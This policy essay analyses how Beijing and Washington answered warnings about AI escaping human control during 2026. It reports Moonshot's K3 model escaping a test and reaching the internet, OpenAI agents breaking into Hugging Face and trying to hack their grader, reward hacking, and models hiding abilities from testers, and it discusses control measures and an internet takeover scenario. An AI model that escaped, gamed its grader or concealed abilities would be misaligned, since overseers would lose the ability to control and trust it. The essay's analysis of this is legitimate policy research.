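Moonshot's engineers had seen related behaviour during training. In K3's technical report, published the same day as the weights, they wrote that agents explore their surroundings more aggressively as they become more capable and their tasks get harder. They warned that agents may try "reward hacking", which means earning a good score without doing the work. K3's behaviour in the test eleven days later fits that description.

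In early experiments with ordinary sandboxes, agents repeatedly crashed or froze the machines by acting in unexpected ways. The engineers did not want to restrict the agents too much, because hard tasks require freedom to experiment. So they built a more strongly isolated environment, in which an agent can do almost anything without damaging anything outside it.

This is a clear case of a Chinese developer changing what it builds because its models misbehaved, the third test set out at the start. But the engineers described the problem as crashing computers, and they solved it by building a stronger container for training. That container stays at Moonshot when a customer downloads the model, while any tendency K3 may have to look for ways around limits would be in every copy.

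Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The British and American institutes released their assessment in between, on 23 July. They were already referring to a planned release by 27 July, and Moonshot kept to it. A cautious developer could use such an interval to learn what outsiders find before deciding whether to go ahead, but nothing indicates that a bad result would have changed the date.

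In July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new individual subscribers because demand was close to exceeding its computing capacity. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, said it would rather give up new revenue than let down existing customers (Lin, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). An outsider who saw only that a Chinese company had limited access to its most powerful model could easily have mistaken this for a safety measure.

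Thorbecke notes that DeepSeek's engineers and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also warn in a recent paper that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Developers at two of China's leading companies have therefore described the danger in their own technical work, where they had little need to please diplomats.

### Pledges and outside tests

The companies' formal promises are harder to connect with anything they have built. The industry alliance's safety pledge, which had 22 signatories by July 2025, is worded so loosely on frontier risks that a company could release almost any model and still claim to have complied.

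Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax have since contributed to a more specific text, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed as contributors. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* recommends testing models before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and keeping the means to take over a system or shut it down.

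But they rank misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They place loss of control among the catastrophic risks, which they say need "forward-looking assessment" because too little is known about what would trigger them. This ranking resembles CAICT's from a year earlier, despite three months of well-publicized escapes in between. They also state that their conclusions do not represent any company's position, so the contributors have made no commitments.

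Independent tests give a better idea of what developers do. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives three companies failing grades: DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. The reviewers concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. DeepSeek's failing grade alone is poor evidence that Chinese developers are unusually careless.

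Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced it and its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Companies use different methods to assess their own models, and one-off tests by outsiders cannot show changes over time. Concordia AI repeats its tests to track those changes.

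In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. This suggests that the extra attention loss of control received in 2025, from TC260's new principle to the scientists' statement in Shanghai, had not yet made models noticeably easier to control. The finding covers developers worldwide, so it does not show that Chinese companies are doing worse than others.

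Commercial incentives may explain the difference. A developer can face legal trouble and bad publicity within days if its model helps a criminal make a weapon. Developers have so far faced much less trouble over models that might resist correction, and in ordinary use a customer may see only that such a model is good at finishing tasks.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are older and cover more of the dangers in the scientists' red lines. The laboratory's voluntary framework calls for work to stop if a model crosses a red line, and none did in the first round of tests in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February.

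### Two reports from Shanghai

At the World AI Conference in July, Alvin Wang Graylin talked to developers and people close to the regulators. He found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance, and he reports that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo focused on the organizations that evaluate models.

Graylin's account in Graylin and colleagues also helps explain the laboratories' behaviour. They find the existing rules burdensome. Several developers argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is likely to test less thoroughly. The argument serves Chinese companies, which want the controls lifted, but it is not absurd. A company that is turning customers away for lack of capacity, as Moonshot did that month, will be reluctant to reserve much computing power for safety tests.

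The laboratories Graylin visited define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work". People who picture it as a useful employee have little reason to ask whether it might take power from them. Local governments supply offices, computing resources and access to leaders, and Graylin reports that their officials are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An AI accident might hurt an official's record on social stability, but the other three criteria reward faster development.

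According to Triolo, China is no longer debating whether it needs AI safety institutions and is now dividing up the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools. Its staff know firsthand how large models work because the laboratory trains its own, and its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of tests. At the conference, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for checking a model's abilities, safety and conduct as an agent throughout the model's life. Groups in Beijing concentrate on deciding which risks deserve testing. Zeng's institute has developed a set of tests that extends to autonomous agents and catastrophic risks.

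Triolo acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. The Shanghai laboratory develops models, receives government support and does commercial work, and it may also evaluate its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its evaluations affect whether regulators approve one.

Graylin's evidence matters more for the question of what gets built. Evaluators can change a product only if developers listen to them or regulators make developers listen. China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, as The Straits Times notes, but do not require them to. A Chinese newspaper relied on an assessment from London and Washington to tell its readers how dangerous K3 was.

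Triolo's evidence matters more for the future. If the leadership ever acts on Xi's call to prevent loss of control, it will need people who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and China now has more of them than in 2025. Graylin himself noticed loss of control gaining attention in some safety institutions, and found unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

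### Models nobody can recall

Moonshot can correct a fault in K3 for customers of its own service, but not in copies that people have downloaded. In London in April 2026, three months before K3 came out, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin supported delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models for this reason.

Huang said on 21 July that Moonshot would stick to open source, and that customers who want to run or adapt a model themselves prefer it. Graylin's interviews suggest that companies choose open source mostly for commercial reasons. Chinese customers pay little for chatbots, so a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, and free weights help win foreign users. Laboratory leaders told him that the government had not pressed them to close their models. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business matter.

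Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff wanted to analyse the intrusion with AI. They found American models less useful because of their tight restrictions, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The freedom that worries people about K3 was useful to them. This helps Chinese developers argue for openness, but it does not answer the objection that released weights cannot be recalled. Attackers can use the same weights, as can someone who carelessly gives an agent too much access.

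Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, expects Beijing to look for a middle way. She thinks officials will forbid clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" while exploring risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and she sees little incentive for a blanket ban. Such a policy could work for open models only if they were tested before release and the weights of any model that failed stayed private. Monitoring after release comes too late, because the developer doesn't know where all the copies are.

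In the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for governing open-source AI, or for reporting incidents and near misses. The episode in which K3 reached the internet was a near miss, and the public learned of it from an American start-up.

### Fear of escape and fear of leakage

In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that China was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. Laboratory leaders had told Graylin they felt no such pressure, and he offered three explanations: they had not yet heard, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The controls China had adopted by late October fit the third explanation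 best, since Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

Some measures that keep technology from foreigners also make it harder for a model to escape human control, while others serve only one purpose:

| Measure | Protects technology from foreigners | Reduces the risk of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Bar foreigners from using the model | Yes | Hardly, because the model still runs in China |
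| Keep the weights on the developer's servers | Largely | Partly, because the developer can watch the model and switch it off |
| Test every model and withhold those that fail | Only incidentally | Yes, if the tests catch the danger |
| Control how a developer runs unreleased models | Partly, by preventing theft | Yes |

Keeping weights on the developer's servers appears to help with both fears, so a Chinese shift to closed models would not show which one motivated it. The motive could also be purely commercial, as at Alibaba.

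The details in the July reports suggest that officials were mainly worried about technology leaking abroad. They were also considering restrictions on semiconductor technology, and a chip design cannot escape human control. Fear of escape could explain why they discussed unreleased models, since one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. But the meetings were reportedly about who abroad might get access to the models, not how Chinese engineers kept them contained.

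## How Beijing and Washington answered the same warnings in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. Neither Beijing nor Washington agreed to slow down. Chinese officials and state media mostly attacked Amodei's motives and his plan, and President Trump dismissed the danger.

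### What the companies asked for

Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development, in case that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that it was time to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He described how the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. That would hurt every connected country, so his warning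 gave Beijing no special reason to fear for China's security.

He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
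3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei did not want to halt the training of new models, and he wrote that the steps in his plan need not come strictly in order. But he wanted the United States to stay ahead while it slowed down. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He predicted that his measures "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. People's Daily Online quoted that prediction to Chinese and foreign readers in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

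Under the plan, China was to negotiate after the United States had restricted Chinese access to chips and increased its own lead. Even a Chinese official who fully believed the warnings about runaway agents would have found this hard to accept.

### Beijing's answer

The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that the *People's Daily* publishes, replied the next day. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as translated in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The tabloid accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

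In a passage of the Chinese text that the Reuters report does not quote, the writer concedes that the rapid progress of AI has "indeed" brought safety risks, ethical hazards and a crisis of technology out of control (技术失控危机), and that these are a problem for all humanity. The writer objects that Amodei would first cut China off from technology and only then negotiate, with conditions, about slowing down together. The commentary uses *shikong* as an argument against American export controls, concluding that shutting China out would increase the danger of loss of control and make "pacing" meaningless.

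The foreign ministry was vaguer. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. In the remarks that Qi reports, Guo called AI consequential for the wellbeing of all humanity but did not discuss whether it could escape control. Many foreign readers thought he was dismissing the risk. He did not deny it, but accusing someone of spreading fear suggests that the danger is exaggerated, so he came closer to rejecting it than the tabloid did.

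China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as American policy. According to Stan, the ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei had published it on his personal website and the White House opposed its main proposal.

The experts whom the *Global Times* interviewed differed on how much of the warning to believe:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had written earlier in the year that the two countries should not neglect AI safety, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.
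- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain political importance and higher valuations when they make AI sound dangerous. He added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.
- Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, was the most dismissive. He described talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

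Global Times' own reporters took a similarly mixed view in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). They accepted that the world had "legitimate safety concerns" to discuss, but pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

Events of the previous week had made any American proposal unwelcome. On 8 September, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of building their models by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote that a deputy director of the CIA had called private Chinese technology companies legitimate targets for spying. He also wrote that a Washington think tank had suggested the US consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China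 was about to reach artificial general intelligence first. Hu concluded that the two countries needed to talk, but that China should prepare for the worst and retaliate for every sanction.

The complaint about a coalition of democracies also came from outside China. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, had criticized Amodei's earlier proposals on similar grounds, arguing that if the risks are as large as he says, governance cannot be limited to one group of countries. It recommended a United Nations process on verifying what developers do.

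Official Chinese voices rejected Amodei's plan and objected to him as the source of the warning, but none of those quoted here denied that AI could get out of control. In an essay published that weekend, the state security minister warned of the danger to the political system from enemies who use AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer attributed Beijing's refusal to geopolitics. He thought China's position could change once its companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. K3's escape was a mild example of such evidence, but it had not changed China's position by September.

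### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the warning more completely. On 14 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, and he gave competition with China as his reason for carrying on with AI development. "We're leading China in AI", he said, and "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times. On his social media site, he also called fears about AI a hoax.

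Other senior Republicans gave the same reason without mocking the danger. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create, but said it was important to stay ahead. Some members of Congress did call for new rules.

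Without the president, Amodei's second step had little chance. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, explained that the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors and write their agreement into law, so that no company could gain by breaking it.

Qi's Chinese interviewees saw little difference between the two American camps. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". His comment is fair insofar as Amodei and Trump both wanted to keep China behind, but he ignores their disagreement. Amodei had agreed to let outside evaluators into his company, while Trump thought the alarm was overblown.

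The two governments ended up with similar policies for different reasons. Washington saw its lead over China as a reason not to slow down. The American wish to keep that lead gave Beijing a reason to distrust anyone who proposed slowing down. Each country could also point to the other's refusal to slow down. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

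### The dialogue that began in May

Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry announced after Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in such talks, which officials had last held in May 2024.

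People outside government had done some of the preparatory work. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings on loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held in Shanghai and Beijing before the summit. Its staff tested possible frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground. They argued to their hosts that working together on such risks "is not a concession".

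Both countries had doubts about the new channel. A *People's Daily* commentary on 1 June welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit almost fruitless on science and technology.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a practical obstacle that would remain even if the leaders trusted each other. Somebody has to evaluate models, decide which results count as dangerous, settle disputes between economic and security agencies, and have the authority to act. If no agency can do these things, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

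### The White House, 24 September

Four months later Xi came to Washington. Two days before their meeting, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also."

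Xi spoke differently in public a few hours later, saying the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, and noted that the leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings from Silicon Valley.

China published an account of the private talks first. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, quotes it at length and notes that the White House had still not issued its own by the following morning. Later that day the White House released a list of results, which ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) summarizes. The positions compare as follows:

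| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "must be kept under human control" | Trump's post: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) |
| Misuse | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | The White House spoke of AI's risks in general |
| Global rules | Xi had promoted a new world AI organization in July | Trump had told the UN he would reject any global mechanism |
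| Dialogue | Both leaders support continuing it, on risks and benefits | A channel on risks and benefits, with a further exchange in November |

According to the Chinese account, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. He may well have said so, though in his own posts that month he seemed to take the opposite view. Chinese officials chose which of his remarks to publish and had an interest in showing that he agreed with Xi.

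Trump was partly right to claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone. In his reported remarks, Xi did not ask either country to slow down. He offered cooperation and complained diplomatically about American restrictions, saying the two sides should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

He was also less specific than he had been in Shanghai in July. In Washington he proposed joint action only against misuse. He stated human control as a principle but did not suggest how to secure it, and the quoted passages do not contain the phrase "loss of control".

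The announced results were modest. The two countries established the dialogue channel and set a follow-up exchange for November. The White House said they also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The agreements ABC News reported did not include shared tests, limits on models or a duty to tell each other about incidents. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

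### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their positions had barely changed. Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (19 November 2026).

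By November Xi had used the phrase about human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, so it was more than a courtesy to his hosts at the White House. But he had already used it in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, before any model had broken out of a test. The meetings of autumn 2026 brought the phrase to a more prominent audience but added little to its content.

### Why Xi sounded more worried than Trump

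One explanation is that Xi is worried. The best evidence is a warning he gave the Politburo back in January about technology getting out of control. An expert writing for Tsinghua CISS also reports that discussions between Chinese and American specialists cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many on both sides think some risks are too large for any one country to handle. These are experts' views, though, and the published accounts do not mention Xi telling Trump about any particular danger.

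Another explanation is that a country in second place benefits when the leader slows down. If only the United States paused, China could catch up quickly, because the gap is small. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. China would gain even more from an American pause if AI is speeding up AI research, since a small American lead might otherwise grow.

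But China's response in September does not fit this explanation well. American executives had just proposed slowing down their own companies. A government that mainly wanted to delay its rival could have praised them or said nothing, but Chinese officials and newspapers attacked them. The chip controls in Amodei's plan explain much of the hostility, and Chinese analysts doubted that the companies would slow down. Even so, Xi did not back a version that suited China better, such as an American pause without the export controls.

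A pause by both countries would be less attractive to Beijing, because it could lock in the current ranking, with China second. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any arrangement that leaves it permanently second. China would have this reason to refuse whether or not it feared runaway AI, so its rejection of Amodei's terms does not show whether it has that fear.

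Xi's wish to win over other countries better explains the timing and the wording. Trump had told the United Nations that he would reject global control of AI, so Xi could present China as the responsible power by repeating a phrase he had used for three years. Beijing had made a similar calculation before. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that China first gave American proposals to discuss AI safety "a cold shoulder" because it resented export controls, but changed its approach after realizing that the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and that talking had little downside.

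Xi may both want influence and be truly concerned about AI. The autumn meetings provide strong evidence only of the desire for influence, because nothing he said in Washington or Shenzhen would have delayed a Chinese developer's work by even a day. An offer of equal and verifiable limits would test his concern better than Amodei's plan did, since Beijing could not refuse it by saying that it kept China behind. Salib would like Washington to seek a mutual deal, but he would back it with a threat of "throttling", which would give Beijing another reason to complain of containment.

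## Whether fear for party rule makes the argument stronger in Beijing

Some advocates of the self-threat argument expect it to work better in Beijing than in Washington, because they think a party that tolerates no rivals has more to fear from an AI that could become one. Max Tegmark has built a diplomatic plan on this idea. In a 2024 interview carried by Newsio, he proposed that China and the United States each impose safety standards on their own companies solely for self-protection, then press other countries to join a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first step needs no treaty, so the plan depends on how much each government fears for itself.

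### Why the party should be afraid

The party has a record of crushing organizations that grow too powerful. In 2020 regulators stopped billionaire Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recalls that they then forced Ant to restructure, while Ma "in effect went into hiding". Singer and Sheehan describe a wider crackdown in which regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States, and destroyed most of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. A party that accepted this much economic damage to discipline businesspeople should be willing to accept more to stop a machine that could govern in its place.

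In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari adds that an autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet. He points out that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had to fear their own subordinates. In the United States, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a highly centralized system, Harari says, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

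Authoritarian governments rely on threats, but *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even their harshest methods cannot frighten a machine into confessing or obeying. The paper predicts that autonomous AI will make these states less secure in the long run, partly because people who lose their jobs to AI may turn against the government.

Harari's scenario supports the self-threat argument less than it first appears to. The ruler gradually hands decisions to the AI, which does not escape anyone's control. This resembles the "passive" loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Harari has said elsewhere that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top. A ruler who took this warning seriously could refuse to delegate important decisions and still let Chinese companies build the most capable models they can.

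The party can act on its fears without worrying about elections, but lobbyists have more influence than advocates assume. Quiet lobbying by Baidu and other companies helped to soften the 2023 rules on generative AI. The party can overrule any company, but it listens to companies when it needs what they make.

### The warning that Elon Musk delivered

Musk made the only known attempt to put the argument to Chinese leaders directly, and Tegmark's account of it is more dramatic than Musk's own. According to Tegmark, Musk told officials that if someone built AGI, a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would control China. He says some of them "really hadn't thought about that", and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

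The dates do not support the claim about regulations. Musk left China on 1 June 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). The regulator had already published draft rules on generative AI in April, according to a timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and China had regulated recommendation algorithms the year before. The final rules in July were weaker than the draft, so if Musk's warning had any effect, it did not make them stricter.

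It is also uncertain whom Musk warned. MIT Technology Review notes a reported meeting with Ding Xuexiang, which neither side made public, and a meeting with Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary. There is no public record of either man repeating the point about the party's survival. TechCentral reported that after Musk described his conversations in July 2023, a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China favoured "human-centred" AI and an international governance framework.

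### Fear that leads to censorship

There is good evidence that party leaders fear what AI could do to their rule. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that this concern has led Beijing to take extraordinary steps. But these steps are rules on what chatbots may say and purges of online content. In one three-month period, the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated material they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Chen Yixin's list of AI risks similarly includes threats from enemies but not AI escaping human control.

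Fear for the regime can even increase the demand for AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) identifies several ways AI systems serve authoritarian practices, including stronger coercion, control of information and "anticipatory repression". Harari notes that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not watch everyone all the time, whereas AI could. A government that worries about its own people may therefore see AI as a means of control long before it sees it as a threat to its power.

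The best reply is that a state can use a system built for censorship for other purposes. China requires public chatbots and the models behind them to pass a review, which MERICS calls a de facto licensing regime. Singer and Sheehan add that earlier rules on algorithms gave regulators a registration system and practical experience with AI companies. A regulator that already makes developers test their models on politics could also make them test for resistance to shutdown.

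That reply shows that Beijing has the means to restrain developers, which many governments lack, but not that fear for party rule would lead officials to use those means this way. Heavy use of AI for surveillance could also make Harari's scenario more likely, since the security services would come to depend on systems they do not fully understand.

### Two ways to lose power

A party that fears for its survival must also consider what happens if the United States develops powerful AI first. The South China Morning Post expected the party to compete for this reason, though it also described the party as so wary of uncontrollable powers that its censors ban supernatural stories from television. Semafor reports that some officials hesitate to regulate chatbots too strictly because they fear "second-tier status" behind the United States. If they worry that censorship slows AI development too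 much, they will worry more about a pause.

A mathematical model helps show why fear for the regime does not settle the matter. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and give racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The best choice then depends on four things:

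- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than coming second;
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system.

A simple calculation that ignores the rival's response shows how large *C* may have to be. Suppose a state that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, while a state that pauses gains nothing. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is negative only when *C* is greater than about 5.7. The state should therefore pause only if it thinks a runaway system would be nearly six times as bad as victory would be good.

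Fear for party rule raises the cost *C*, because leaders who value their own power will count losing it as an extra cost. But it also raises the winner's advantage *W* if they believe that an American victory would let Washington weaken or overthrow them. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage lowers the cost at which pausing makes sense, so a larger one raises it. The same fear therefore gives a Chinese leader reasons both for and against pausing, and the model does not determine which are stronger.

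China's present position makes restraint harder still. In the model, the two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and by Stanford's measure China is only slightly behind. A country that is behind may also race while the leader pauses, because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues assume that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, including the rival of the state that built it, so a Chinese pause would not protect the party from an American accident.

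Singer and Sheehan's history gives some support to the opposite view. They find that Beijing loosens control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. It relaxed its draft rules in 2023, when ChatGPT had embarrassed Chinese developers and youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the party should find it easier to impose limits. But they also point out that the economy remains weak, which gives Beijing a reason to keep control loose despite its technological confidence. When the party tightened control in the past, it mostly did so over ideology.

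In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) concludes that even a state that trusts its own AI governance will face military and economic pressure to build more advanced systems, so lasting restraint almost always requires a way to verify what rivals are doing. This applies to both Beijing and Washington. Tegmark's first step, in which each country acts alone, would be hard to sustain without such verification.

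### Confidence in control

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China disagreed with Tegmark in the same news report. She would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for party rule, because people had made similar predictions about the internet and "they all proved to be false". She expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it could do inside China. Chinese leaders may well think they can control AI, since they have already brought the internet and the country's richest companies under control.

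Whether their confidence is justified depends on how much a runaway AI would resemble what they have already brought under control. Officials controlled the internet by putting pressure on the people who ran and used it. They could make Jack Ma disappear from public life, but *Algorithmic A-Legality* is right that nobody can do this to software. Copies of a model are also hard to find. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk, and that a few processors can run a model that took tens of thousands of them to train.

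The party still has some advantages. A runaway system would need computers to run on, and data centre owners in China must obey if officials order them to shut down. Such an order would help against a system that spreads slowly or is easy to detect. It would help much less if copies were running abroad, or if hospitals and power companies depended on those computers.

The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* suggests that the party's confidence has limits. It describes an instinct for overregulation and cautious, gradual change that could hold back Xi's plans for AI. This caution might slow dangerous projects along with harmless ones, even if no official accepted that losing control of AI would threaten China's own security.

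### News that does not reach the top

Leaders cannot act on a danger that their subordinates hide from them. Political scientists use the term "dictator's dilemma" for a ruler's difficulty in learning the truth from people who fear him. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models how autocracies distort information and uses the gap between Soviet and Western estimates as historical data.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how local officials in China might hide AI risks from Beijing. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. The essay's hypothetical case is an AI laboratory that becomes a "regional champion", which local officials depend on for growth and prestige. They would delay inspections and help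 the laboratory adjust its safety tests, and their superiors in Beijing would hear that everything was fine.

The same essay describes how Beijing solved the pollution problem by sending central inspection teams that bypassed local authorities. The party also has committees inside technology companies and research institutes, and these could report directly to higher officials. The essay suggests that if these committees cared about AI safety, China might avoid the kind of boardroom conflict in which OpenAI's safety-minded directors lost their seats.

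These remedies would work less well for AI than they did for smog. Anyone in Beijing could see the air was dirty, so leaders knew the reports were false. A model that hides its abilities from testers leaves no such visible sign, and an inspector from the capital would need considerable technical skill to notice. Bad news can also arrive from outside, as when an American company disclosed the escape of Kimi K3, but then Chinese leaders have to trust a foreign source.

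### Who delivers the warning

Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious when Americans tell them that powerful AI is bad for China. In September 2026 they dismissed Dario Amodei's plan partly because it would have widened the American lead. Musk, who owns a car factory in China, told listeners in 2023 that he had "some vested interests in China". Those interests may have made his warning more welcome in Beijing, but they made it less credible in Washington.

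The people who argue most openly that losing control of AI would threaten party rule are foreigners, whom officials are least likely to trust. A Chinese messenger would avoid that suspicion, but well-connected scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zheng Nanning warn of a danger to humanity, not to the party.

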